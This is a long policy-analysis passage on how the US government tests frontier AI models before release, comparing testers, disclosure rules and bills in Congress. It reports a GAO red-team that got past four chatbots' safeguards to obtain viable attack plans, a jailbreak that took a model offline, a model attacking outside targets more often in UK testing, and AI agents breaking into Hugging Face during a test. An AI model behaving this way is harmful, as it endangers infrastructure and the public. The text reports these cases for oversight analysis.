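The law requires the executive branch to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees oversee the NSA and can read classified material, so they are well placed to ask about the benchmark. But officials could argue that testing a commercial product is not an intelligence activity, and the Commerce Department answers mainly to other committees.

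Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was one of the five senators who wrote in August. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from his office, criticizes the "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security. Warner may have known more than he could say and wanted the answers in public. But if one of the best-placed members of Congress had to ask which standards applied, closed oversight was probably not working well by then. Even a well-briefed committee can't tell a hospital what it has learned from secret documents.

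Congress may soon press harder. Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). They will then run the committees, which will let them choose the subjects of hearings and issue subpoenas.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, could examine whether officials followed their own rules. The NSA, Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security each have one. They can read classified records and report to Congress, but the defence secretary or the director of national intelligence can stop an NSA audit on national-security grounds if he notifies Congress. A larger gap is that the White House, whose Office of the National Cyber Director received the customer lists, has no inspector general. Inspectors general also have less job security since Trump dismissed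 about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, showed in 2026 that it can check developers without their permission. That spring, its investigators covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, two with a scenario about an explosive device and two with one about an attack on the electrical grid. They got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information from each within 12 hours. After consulting experts, GAO concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable.

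MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO published these findings on 18 November but withheld the prompts, the methods and the names of the platforms in the detailed results. The developers could respond in writing, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. Customers therefore can't use the report to find the safest product, but GAO did warn the public about a danger without giving out instructions. However, GAO tested products already on sale, so it could not have changed their release.

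A congressional committee could also ask GAO to review the government's own testing. That would be harder, because GAO's access to the intelligence agencies has long been disputed. GAO can recommend changes to an agency but can't order them.

Courts can issue orders only when someone with the right to sue brings a case. In March 2026, during the dispute over military use, federal judge Rita Lin paused the government's ban on Anthropic's products. She wrote that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic" and called this illegal retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. A senior Pentagon official said the judgment contained dozens of factual errors. The case shows that a developer can sometimes stop a government sanction, but the order gives nothing to enforce to a customer who thinks officials were too lenient with a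 model.

The judge in Protect Democracy's case can read the withheld records in private and order the release of any parts that the law doesn't protect. That could make some or all of the framework public, but it would not show whether officials had tested a particular model well.

Whistleblowers are the last resort. The law protects intelligence agency employees who take serious concerns about classified work to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but not those who give classified information to a newspaper. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. These employees may know what a government test found and whether managers ignored the findings.

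Much of what the public knows about the scheme, including the June instruction to CAISI and the account of the August briefings, already comes from anonymous sources. Journalists need such sources, but readers can't easily check them, and the people involved take a risk. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the testing centre had begun reporting informally to the White House, and they asked for anonymity to protect current staff.

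### A published charter for secret decisions

The NSA already takes part in a process with public rules and secret decisions. When a federal agency discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer so the flaw gets fixed, or keep it secret and use it for spying or law enforcement. Keeping it secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. Agencies weigh this choice together under the Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process, a charter the White House published on 15 November 2017.

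The charter names the agencies on the review board and makes the NSA its secretariat. The board must consider factors including how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, and how much disclosure might harm relations with companies and allies. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that disagrees can appeal to a higher level. The charter also requires an annual report with an unclassified summary.

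The individual decisions stay secret because naming a flaw would reveal it, but publishing a total is harmless. In early 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released a one-page report that gave a total of 39 disclosed flaws for 2023. It left out the number that agencies had kept secret, so readers couldn't work out what share the government disclosed.

Publishing the charter let outsiders criticise its rules. They pointed out, for example, that an agency can avoid review if it obtains a flaw under a nondisclosure agreement. They still can't check whether the board follows the charter in a particular case. The charter is evidence that the NSA can work under published criteria, but weaker evidence that publishing them improves the decisions.

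It also came after years of pressure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued in 2014 for an earlier version of the policy and received a heavily redacted copy the next year. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which used a leaked NSA hacking tool, disrupted British hospitals and drew attention to the software flaws that governments keep secret. Protect Democracy's lawsuit might likewise produce a partial text first and a full one much later.

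### What British testers publish

UK AISI, the British testing institute, publishes more about results than the software-flaw process does, but keeps many of its methods confidential. It said in 2024 that it would publish selected results, would leave out sensitive or proprietary information, and would not certify any system as safe.

Readers could learn from the institute's account of GPT-6 Astra that the model attacked outside targets more often than an earlier one, which OpenAI's summary had not made clear. Reporting this did not require the institute to publish anything a criminal could use.

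But the British practice also has gaps, because the institute chooses what to publish and has reported in detail on only some of the models it has tested. Its fuller report on Astra came out more than three weeks after the launch, when many customers would already have been using the model. A fixed rule, such as requiring a short summary for every tested model on its release date, would prevent officials and developers from publishing only convenient results.

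### What the government could safely disclose

The American government could publish much of what the critics want without exposing the benchmark. The table sets out one possible division.

| Information | When to publish | What to withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework rules and the definition of a covered model | Now | Details of secure storage |
| Legal authority for the scheme | Now | Lawyers' confidential advice |
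| Criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the number chosen | Now | Names, unless the partner agrees |
| Which models the government tested, in which version and for how long | On release | Products not yet announced |
| Whether testers raised a serious concern | On release if the developer has fixed it; otherwise after a fixed delay | The technique and the affected component |
| Whether the developer resolved the concern | With the previous item | Details that would help undo the fix |
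| Accidents during testing | Once contained | Flaws without a patch |
| Yearly totals of tests, concerns and fixes | Every year | Nothing |

The fixed delay is the most debatable entry. Customers would use a model for weeks without knowing about an unresolved concern. If the problem is a capability the developer can't remove, waiting may not make publication safer, though the government could use the delay to warn hospitals and power companies in confidence.

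Knowing which models the government tested also makes its silence more informative. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious flaw. The government tests 50 models, including 10 of the flawed ones, and finds the flaw in eight of those 10, with no false alarms. A customer then considers a model the government has said nothing about.

| What the government publishes | Chance that this model has a serious flaw |
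| --- | --- |
| Nothing about any model | 20% |
| The eight concerns | 13% (12 of 92) |
| The eight concerns and the list of tested models | 5% if tested (2 of 42), 20% if untested (10 of 50) |

These numbers are invented, and real testers would miss some flaws and misjudge others. The example also assumes that flawed models are as likely to be tested as sound ones. If riskier developers tend to stay out, as Birch did when it faced no threat, an untested model would be more dangerous than the table shows, and customers would have more reason to want the list.

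## Who should run the tests

Even full disclosure couldn't make up for testers who lack the skill to find flaws or have a reason to ignore them. The main candidates are the NSA, the Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISSI), the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, UK AISI, and private auditors that developers hire. None does well on every point in the table.

| | NSA | Commerce centre | Super Intelligence Force | UK AISI | Private auditors |
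| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical skill | Very strong on cyber | Strong, in a small team | No testers of its own reported | Strong | Varies by firm |
| Access to secrets | Full | Some, through classified work | Full | British ones; American ones if the NSA shares them | Usually none |
| Independence from developers | High | Fairly high, but needs their cooperation | Uncertain | Fairly high, but needs their cooperation | Low, since developers choose and pay them |
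| Independence from politicians | Limited | Low and falling | None | Free of American ones, answers to British ministers | High |
| Staff and money | Ample | $10 million a year | Not published | About eight times the Commerce centre's budget | Whatever developers will pay |

### The NSA's expertise and its conflicts

The NSA has the best claim to run the cyber tests. Its staff break into foreign computer systems and help protect American ones, so they know which steps of an attack are hard and which a model could speed up. They can build test tasks around flaws that nobody outside the agency knows about. The agency can also afford the work. Its 2013 budget was more than $10 billion, according to a leaked document, which is about a thousand times what the Commerce centre gets, though most of that pays for intelligence work.

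The NSA director probably both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the technical expertise to catch errors. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, says in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that a developer can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". This is true of models on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But the NSA needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model, so a developer that declines the programme also avoids the label until launch.

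Many bodies both write a test and decide who passes it. A driving-test agency does this, but learners can read the rules beforehand and complain about an examiner. Under the public text of the order, a developer can't do either. Suppose a model scores 57 and the threshold is 60 (invented numbers). A director who wanted early access to that model could lower the threshold to 55 and describe the change as routine maintenance.

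The NSA could show that the director hadn't moved the threshold after seeing the score, without revealing the threshold. Before each test, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that contains the threshold. If the document also contained a long random number, nobody could work back from the code to the text, but any later change to the text would change the code. An inspector general could then check the document against the published code.

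The other objection, that the NSA has a conflict of interest, is harder to fix. The agency uses software flaws for spying, so a model that finds them is valuable to it. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta reported. A low threshold would bring more models to the government before release, so the agency has a reason to set it low.

If NSA testers used a developer's model to find an unknown software flaw, they would also have to choose between getting it patched and keeping it secret. Under the White House order, the Treasury consults the NSA director on the clearinghouse that coordinates patches, so an agency that benefits from unpatched software helps shape how it gets patched. The government's charter for deciding whether to disclose flaws exempts some that an agency obtains under a nondisclosure agreement. Developers provide their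 models under nondisclosure terms, and the unpublished framework may determine whether the exemption covers flaws found with those models.

Since 2019 the NSA has had a separate Cybersecurity Directorate for its defensive work, but the same director runs both sides. The president can also dismiss the director at will, as Trump did with General Timothy Haugh in April 2025 without publicly giving a reason.

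### The Dual_EC_DRBG encryption standard

The NSA has probably weakened a security standard for intelligence purposes before. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating the random numbers that encryption software uses to make secret keys. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which relies on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It computes sQ and releases most of the result as output, then computes sP to get its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number d such that P = dQ. Then

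d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

That person could take an output, try about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, and multiply by d to get the generator's next secret number. They could then predict every later output.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possible trapdoor in 2007, without claiming that anyone had planted it. NIST kept the method. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using the method and removed it from the standard in 2015. The NSA has never publicly admitted planting a trapdoor.

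The comparison with AI testing is imperfect because weak encryption was useful to the NSA, whereas a faulty benchmark would misinform the agency about tools that attackers could use against networks it defends. There is no evidence that the NSA has manipulated the benchmark. But Shumow and Ferguson could find the trapdoor only because NIST had published the method, and nobody outside government can examine a classified benchmark that way.

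In 2014 an advisory committee urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. Under EO 14409, by contrast, the NSA director decides and NIST only gives advice.

### The Commerce centre's budget, directors and reporting line

CAISSI tests the leading developers' models for biological, chemical and cyber dangers. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press. If each evaluator cost $400,000 a year including computing (an invented figure), that would pay for 25 people. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may want this out of self-interest, because a short-staffed reviewer can delay a launch.

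The centre lost two directors in four months. Collin Burns left in April after only a few days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reported that a department official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run the centre alongside his main job.

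Removing Burns might have protected the centre from bias towards Anthropic, a former employer, but officials could instead have kept Burns out of decisions about the company. Many of the people who can test frontier models have worked for a developer, and a centre that won't hire them loses much of the available expertise. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk a month earlier, and that dispute may have influenced the removal more than the risk of bias did.

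Fall's job also went beyond testing. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that he was behind the June talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The head of the testing centre was therefore negotiating over a sanction his own department had imposed.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In November, former officials told the Associated Press about informal reporting to the White House, which may be the same arrangement.

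Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's work, and that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point about influence, because Cabinet members and the National Cyber Director dealt with OpenAI over the release of GPT-5.6, and testers who work near those officials are more likely to be heard.

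The record so far fits the critics' reading better. Officials had already told the centre to pause its public reports in June, and a director lost his job over a past employer. A larger budget and a return to publishing would be good evidence for the supporters. Both sides could be right if the testers gain influence over releases while outsiders lose confidence in their results.

### A task force that coordinates

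Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who leads the Super Intelligence Force, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. His three vice chairs head the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

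The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to make its recommendations, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They are therefore due around 12 February 2027. Stan also reported that two of the Force's leaders, Clayton and Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the White House accord. A third, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The reported charter also includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to give such warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

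None of this is testing, and no report seems to mention the Force having its own laboratory or evaluators, so it would have to rely on the NSA, CAISSI or outside firms. The Force does want a way to check companies' claims, though. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, the vice chair who runs the personnel office, said the government wouldn't simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce.

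The Force isn't independent of politicians, and Trump gave it the job of keeping America ahead in AI. A test result that would delay an American product conflicts with that job. Breaking Defense describes a similar conflict over the June order. Hours before the planned signing, Trump rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day preview period because he didn't want to endanger America's lead. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could take part without delaying releases. Sacks is now an outside participant in the Force.

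Sacks and Kupor also have commercial ties. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Their experience may help the Force understand the industry but is a poor basis for judging whether a product is safe.

Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers have one, called FINRA, which can fine or expel its members under the SEC's supervision. Expulsion is a serious threat because most brokers can't legally deal with the public unless they belong, but an AI company that left a purely voluntary body could keep selling its models.

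### What a foreign tester can add

Trump can't dismiss UK AISI's director or stop the institute from publishing. It has about $80 million a year, according to the Associated Press, and has published findings that were unwelcome to an American developer. It is part of Britain's science ministry, not GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, so its own officials don't collect software flaws for spying.

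The British institute still depends on American goodwill. Developers supply their models by agreement, and if the September reports are right, the White House has already asked two of them to make the institute wait. The NSA and GCHQ have shared secrets since the 1940s, so the Americans could let British testers see the classified benchmark, but nobody has reported that they have. British ministers also want investment from the companies whose products the institute tests, which may make them less willing to defend an awkward report.

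UK AISI therefore can't replace an American tester. It has no power over an American release and no duty to warn American hospitals or power companies. It is valuable because it gives a second opinion that the US government doesn't control.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Private evaluators can hire quickly and pay salaries that governments can't match. Most lack access to classified material, although cleared research centres could do the work that requires it. The main weakness of private evaluators is that they need the developer's money and permission.

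The accord of 29 September relies heavily on such auditors. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they are to assess whether the systems work as their designers intended, which is a different question from whether a model could break into a bank for someone who wanted it to. The one-page document also has each company monitor its own models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

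On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December but gave themselves until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls, CNA reported. The auditors may therefore start work a month before those standards exist. The companies aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January, when they may have little or nothing to review. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). If the Forum writes the auditing standards, the companies will control the rules as well as the choice of auditor, the fee and who reads the report.

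The accord does not seem to be legally binding. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found in early October that nothing gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. The Force has since set up its working group, but nobody has reported any penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go further by hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to this on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could examine a model months before launch, while employees are using it and the developer can still retrain it. The government's 30-day testing window comes too late for that. However, the Associated Press points out that companies can limit what outside evaluators see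 and can stop using them.

### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped depending on their clients

An experiment in India suggests a way to make private auditors more honest. In Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

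Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into 233 that would follow new rules and 240 that would continue as before. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. This difference held even among auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules, so the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular firms. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average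 of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

Suppose an AI auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects that a critical report would raise its chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points. Writing that report would cost the auditor an expected $1 million a year. If a lottery chose next year's auditor and a fund paid the fee, the report would not reduce the auditor's expected income.

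The six companies in the accord could try this without waiting for a law. They could pay into a fund, let CAISSI draw the auditors by lot, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. Auditors who also sell other services to the developers would still risk losing that business, so the scheme would need to limit it.

Other parts of the experiment apply less well to AI. Pollution auditors can use standard instruments to check emissions against a legal limit, but AI auditors have no agreed standard yet. With six companies and a handful of qualified auditors, random assignment would often pair the same ones again. The researchers also introduced several changes together, so random assignment alone might have achieved less.

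The largest difference is that Gujarat's regulator received the audits and could shut a plant down, which gave plants a reason to clean up once the readings became accurate. Under the accord, the audit report goes to a committee of the company's own board. Paying AI auditors from a central fund would probably make their reports more truthful, but the evidence that it would make the models safer is therefore much weaker.

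### Would dividing the work help?

The five candidates are good at different things. The NSA is best at detecting dangerous cyber capabilities. CAISSI is best placed to change what developers release, because it has agreements with the leading companies and its testers have worked with their engineers on fixes. The Force could give defenders the most time, because it connects the intelligence agencies with infrastructure operators and is setting up the early-warning system. UK AISI does the most to build outsiders' trust. Embedded auditors also help with detection by watching models still in internal use, which government testers rarely see.

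Splitting the work this way would also reduce the NSA's conflicts of interest. The NSA would write and run the secret tasks, NIST would set the threshold with the NSA's advice, and CAISSI would deal with the developers and publish what it safely could. An NSA director who wanted early access to a model could not get it by moving the threshold.

A second tester also catches some of the flaws the first one misses. Suppose each of two testers misses a serious flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 9% of the time. But testers who use the same methods tend to make the same mistakes. If half of each tester's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss the flaw about 18% of the time. A second tester with different tools and training is therefore worth more than a second team from the same agency.

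Dividing the work among several testers increases the risk of a leak, because the model could leak from any tester that has a copy. Testers working one after another would also soon use up the 30 days. They could instead work at the same time, and those that don't use classified tasks could test the model on the developer's servers rather than on their own copies.

Officials from several offices reportedly already review models under the framework, but no single agency is in charge, so no one is accountable for the result. It would help to name one official to decide whether a model is covered and another to tell the developer what the testers found.

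If the administration made only one change, it should transfer the authority to set the threshold from the NSA director to NIST. The NSA would keep the work it does best, and NIST could start with its current staff, because choosing a threshold takes far fewer people than running the tests.

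## What a legal duty to submit models would change

Only a law could make an unwilling developer hand over a model, even if NIST had the threshold. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills that would make testing compulsory. Such a law could bring in developers that now stay away, but it wouldn't make the tests better. It could also make a wrong result more harmful, because a government that can block releases can block a safe model by mistake.

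### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills have a similar structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation system for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. It grew out of a longer June draft that still included a voluntary federal testing programme, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in 29 days. Developers can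 calculate their own total, whereas under EO 14409 they have to ask the government whether their model is covered.

Under the FRONTIER Act, private verification organisations would test models and judge whether developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risks. The government would license these organisations and could revoke a licence for poor work, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach. Developers would also have to disclose risks and report incidents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* describes a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

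On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is stricter. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies' own staff used them and again before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think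 this power would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other provisions would not take effect for another 18 months. That delay is longer than the four to seven months by which the best open-weight models trail closed ones on UK AISI's cyber tests.

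Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a true licence, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must submit | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations (July text) | Frontier developers; no threshold reported | Developers of advanced models; no threshold reported |
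| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What developers or officials publish | Risk disclosures (July text) | No rule reported | No rule reported |
| Can the government block a release? | Yes, but without binding federal safety standards | Yes, and models must meet government standards | Yes, since every release needs approval |

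All three bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again.

### Anthropic's October draft and Amodei's November proposal

Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his own outline for a law on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main proposals:

- a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
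- independent safety tests, with government authority to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators with "employee-like access"
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a much weaker draft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would have needed an order from a federal judge. The narrow jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline in June would probably not have met that standard. Hashim (2026),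 in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

Anthropic has already taken some of the November steps alone, and Amodei says the company delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. That does little for the public if a competitor carries on as before, because an attacker needs only one capable model. For the same reason, a single leading developer that withdraws from testing can put the public at risk even if all the others stay. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff calls this a "collective action problem", because a company that puts safety first may fall behind those that don't. A law could remove much of that disadvantage among American companies by imposing the same delay on all of them.

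### What European and Illinois law already requires

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also run its own tests on the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

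The Commission can then evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents don't show whether it is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

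A provider can release a model in Europe without waiting for the Commission to test or approve it, so these powers don't amount to a general licence. But they do cover companies that reject voluntary commitments. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the rules, yet the rules still apply to any general-purpose model it puts on the European market.

Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a summary of Baker McKenzie lawyer Tam's survey of frontier AI laws. This isn't a licence either, because the audit can come after release. If a company releases a model in March and is audited in November, the audit can show whether it met its obligations, but customers will have used the model for eight months. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents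 since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks of this kind, which involve much less government testing than the three bills in Congress.

### How large the penalty must be

A duty to submit changes a developer's decision only if breaking the law costs more than obeying it. Birch, the invented developer with the riskier model, loses $25 million by submitting when nobody threatens it. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If refusal counted as one violation, Birch would save $24 million by paying the fine instead of submitting.

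Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would fine companies up to $2 million a day. At the maximum rate, the total would exceed Birch's loss on the 13th day. The power to suspend a model is probably a stronger incentive than either fine, since a ban would cost Birch $200 million. That power already exists, as Anthropic learned in June, but a statute could specify in advance when officials may use it.

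### Models that a law can still miss

A mandatory law doesn't necessarily cover the right models. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The SAFE AI Act would handle such a case better because its evaluators would test models before internal use.

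A threshold based on computing would also miss capable models if training became more efficient. Suppose that each year developers need only a third of the computing they needed the year before to reach the same capability (an invented rate). A model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations this year is above the FRONTIER Act's line. Next year an equally capable model would need only 4 × 10²⁵ and would fall below it. A threshold based on capability, like the one in EO 14409, doesn't have this problem.

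Tests can also stay classified when the law requires developers to submit their models. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, some of the department's tests would have been classified. Congress would still have had to publish the law, including the definition of a covered model and the penalties.

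### Delay and the burden on small companies

A compulsory review can delay a launch for longer than the test takes. If a team reviews one model at a time and each review takes 30 days, it finishes about 12 a year. If developers submit 15 a year, three models will be waiting at the end of the first year and six at the end of the second. A model submitted then would wait about six months for its review to start. Its developer could launch anyway under EO 14409, but would have to wait if a licence were required.

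The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed requirement for assessment before release would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. It adds that with only about five frontier labs to test, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry that has to start from nothing.

Congress could set a deadline after which a developer may release its model unless the regulator has given written reasons to block the release. This would protect developers from a slow agency, but some models would then reach the public untested. Embedded evaluators are a better answer because they can start months before the planned launch. They would cost more, and Congress would have to fund them.

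Opponents of regulation also worry that large companies can afford to comply while small ones can't. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, made this argument about inconsistent state laws. He wants one national standard, so his argument isn't against mandatory testing itself.

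A threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes nearly all small companies. At an assumed price of $2 for an hour's use of one chip, the 29-day training run described above would cost about $140 million. But the FRONTIER Act also counts substantial modifications to a model. If a start-up took an open-weight model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and added 6 × 10²⁴ of its own, the total would exceed the threshold. The law should specify whether the start-up would then have the same duties as OpenAI.

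### Immature tests and guarded developers

Critics can point to the tests' poor record. Reviewers found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, and a cyber benchmark with too few tasks can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. If Congress wrote such a test into law, its errors could last for years. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, even changing the definition of a covered model would have required a joint resolution of Congress.

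Testing is also getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do. Her institute still wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer.

Congress can require testing without prescribing the test, and Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for this, since its verifiers could keep improving their methods. This flexibility addresses outdated tests but not wrong verdicts. Under the current order, a model that crosses the threshold by chance gets a month's government preview if its developer agrees. Under a licence, the same mistake could keep a useful product off the market, and failing to detect a dangerous model could give it official approval. Blocking a release therefore needs much better evidence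 than examining a model does. A regulator should have to repeat a borderline test, give its reasons and let the developer challenge them.

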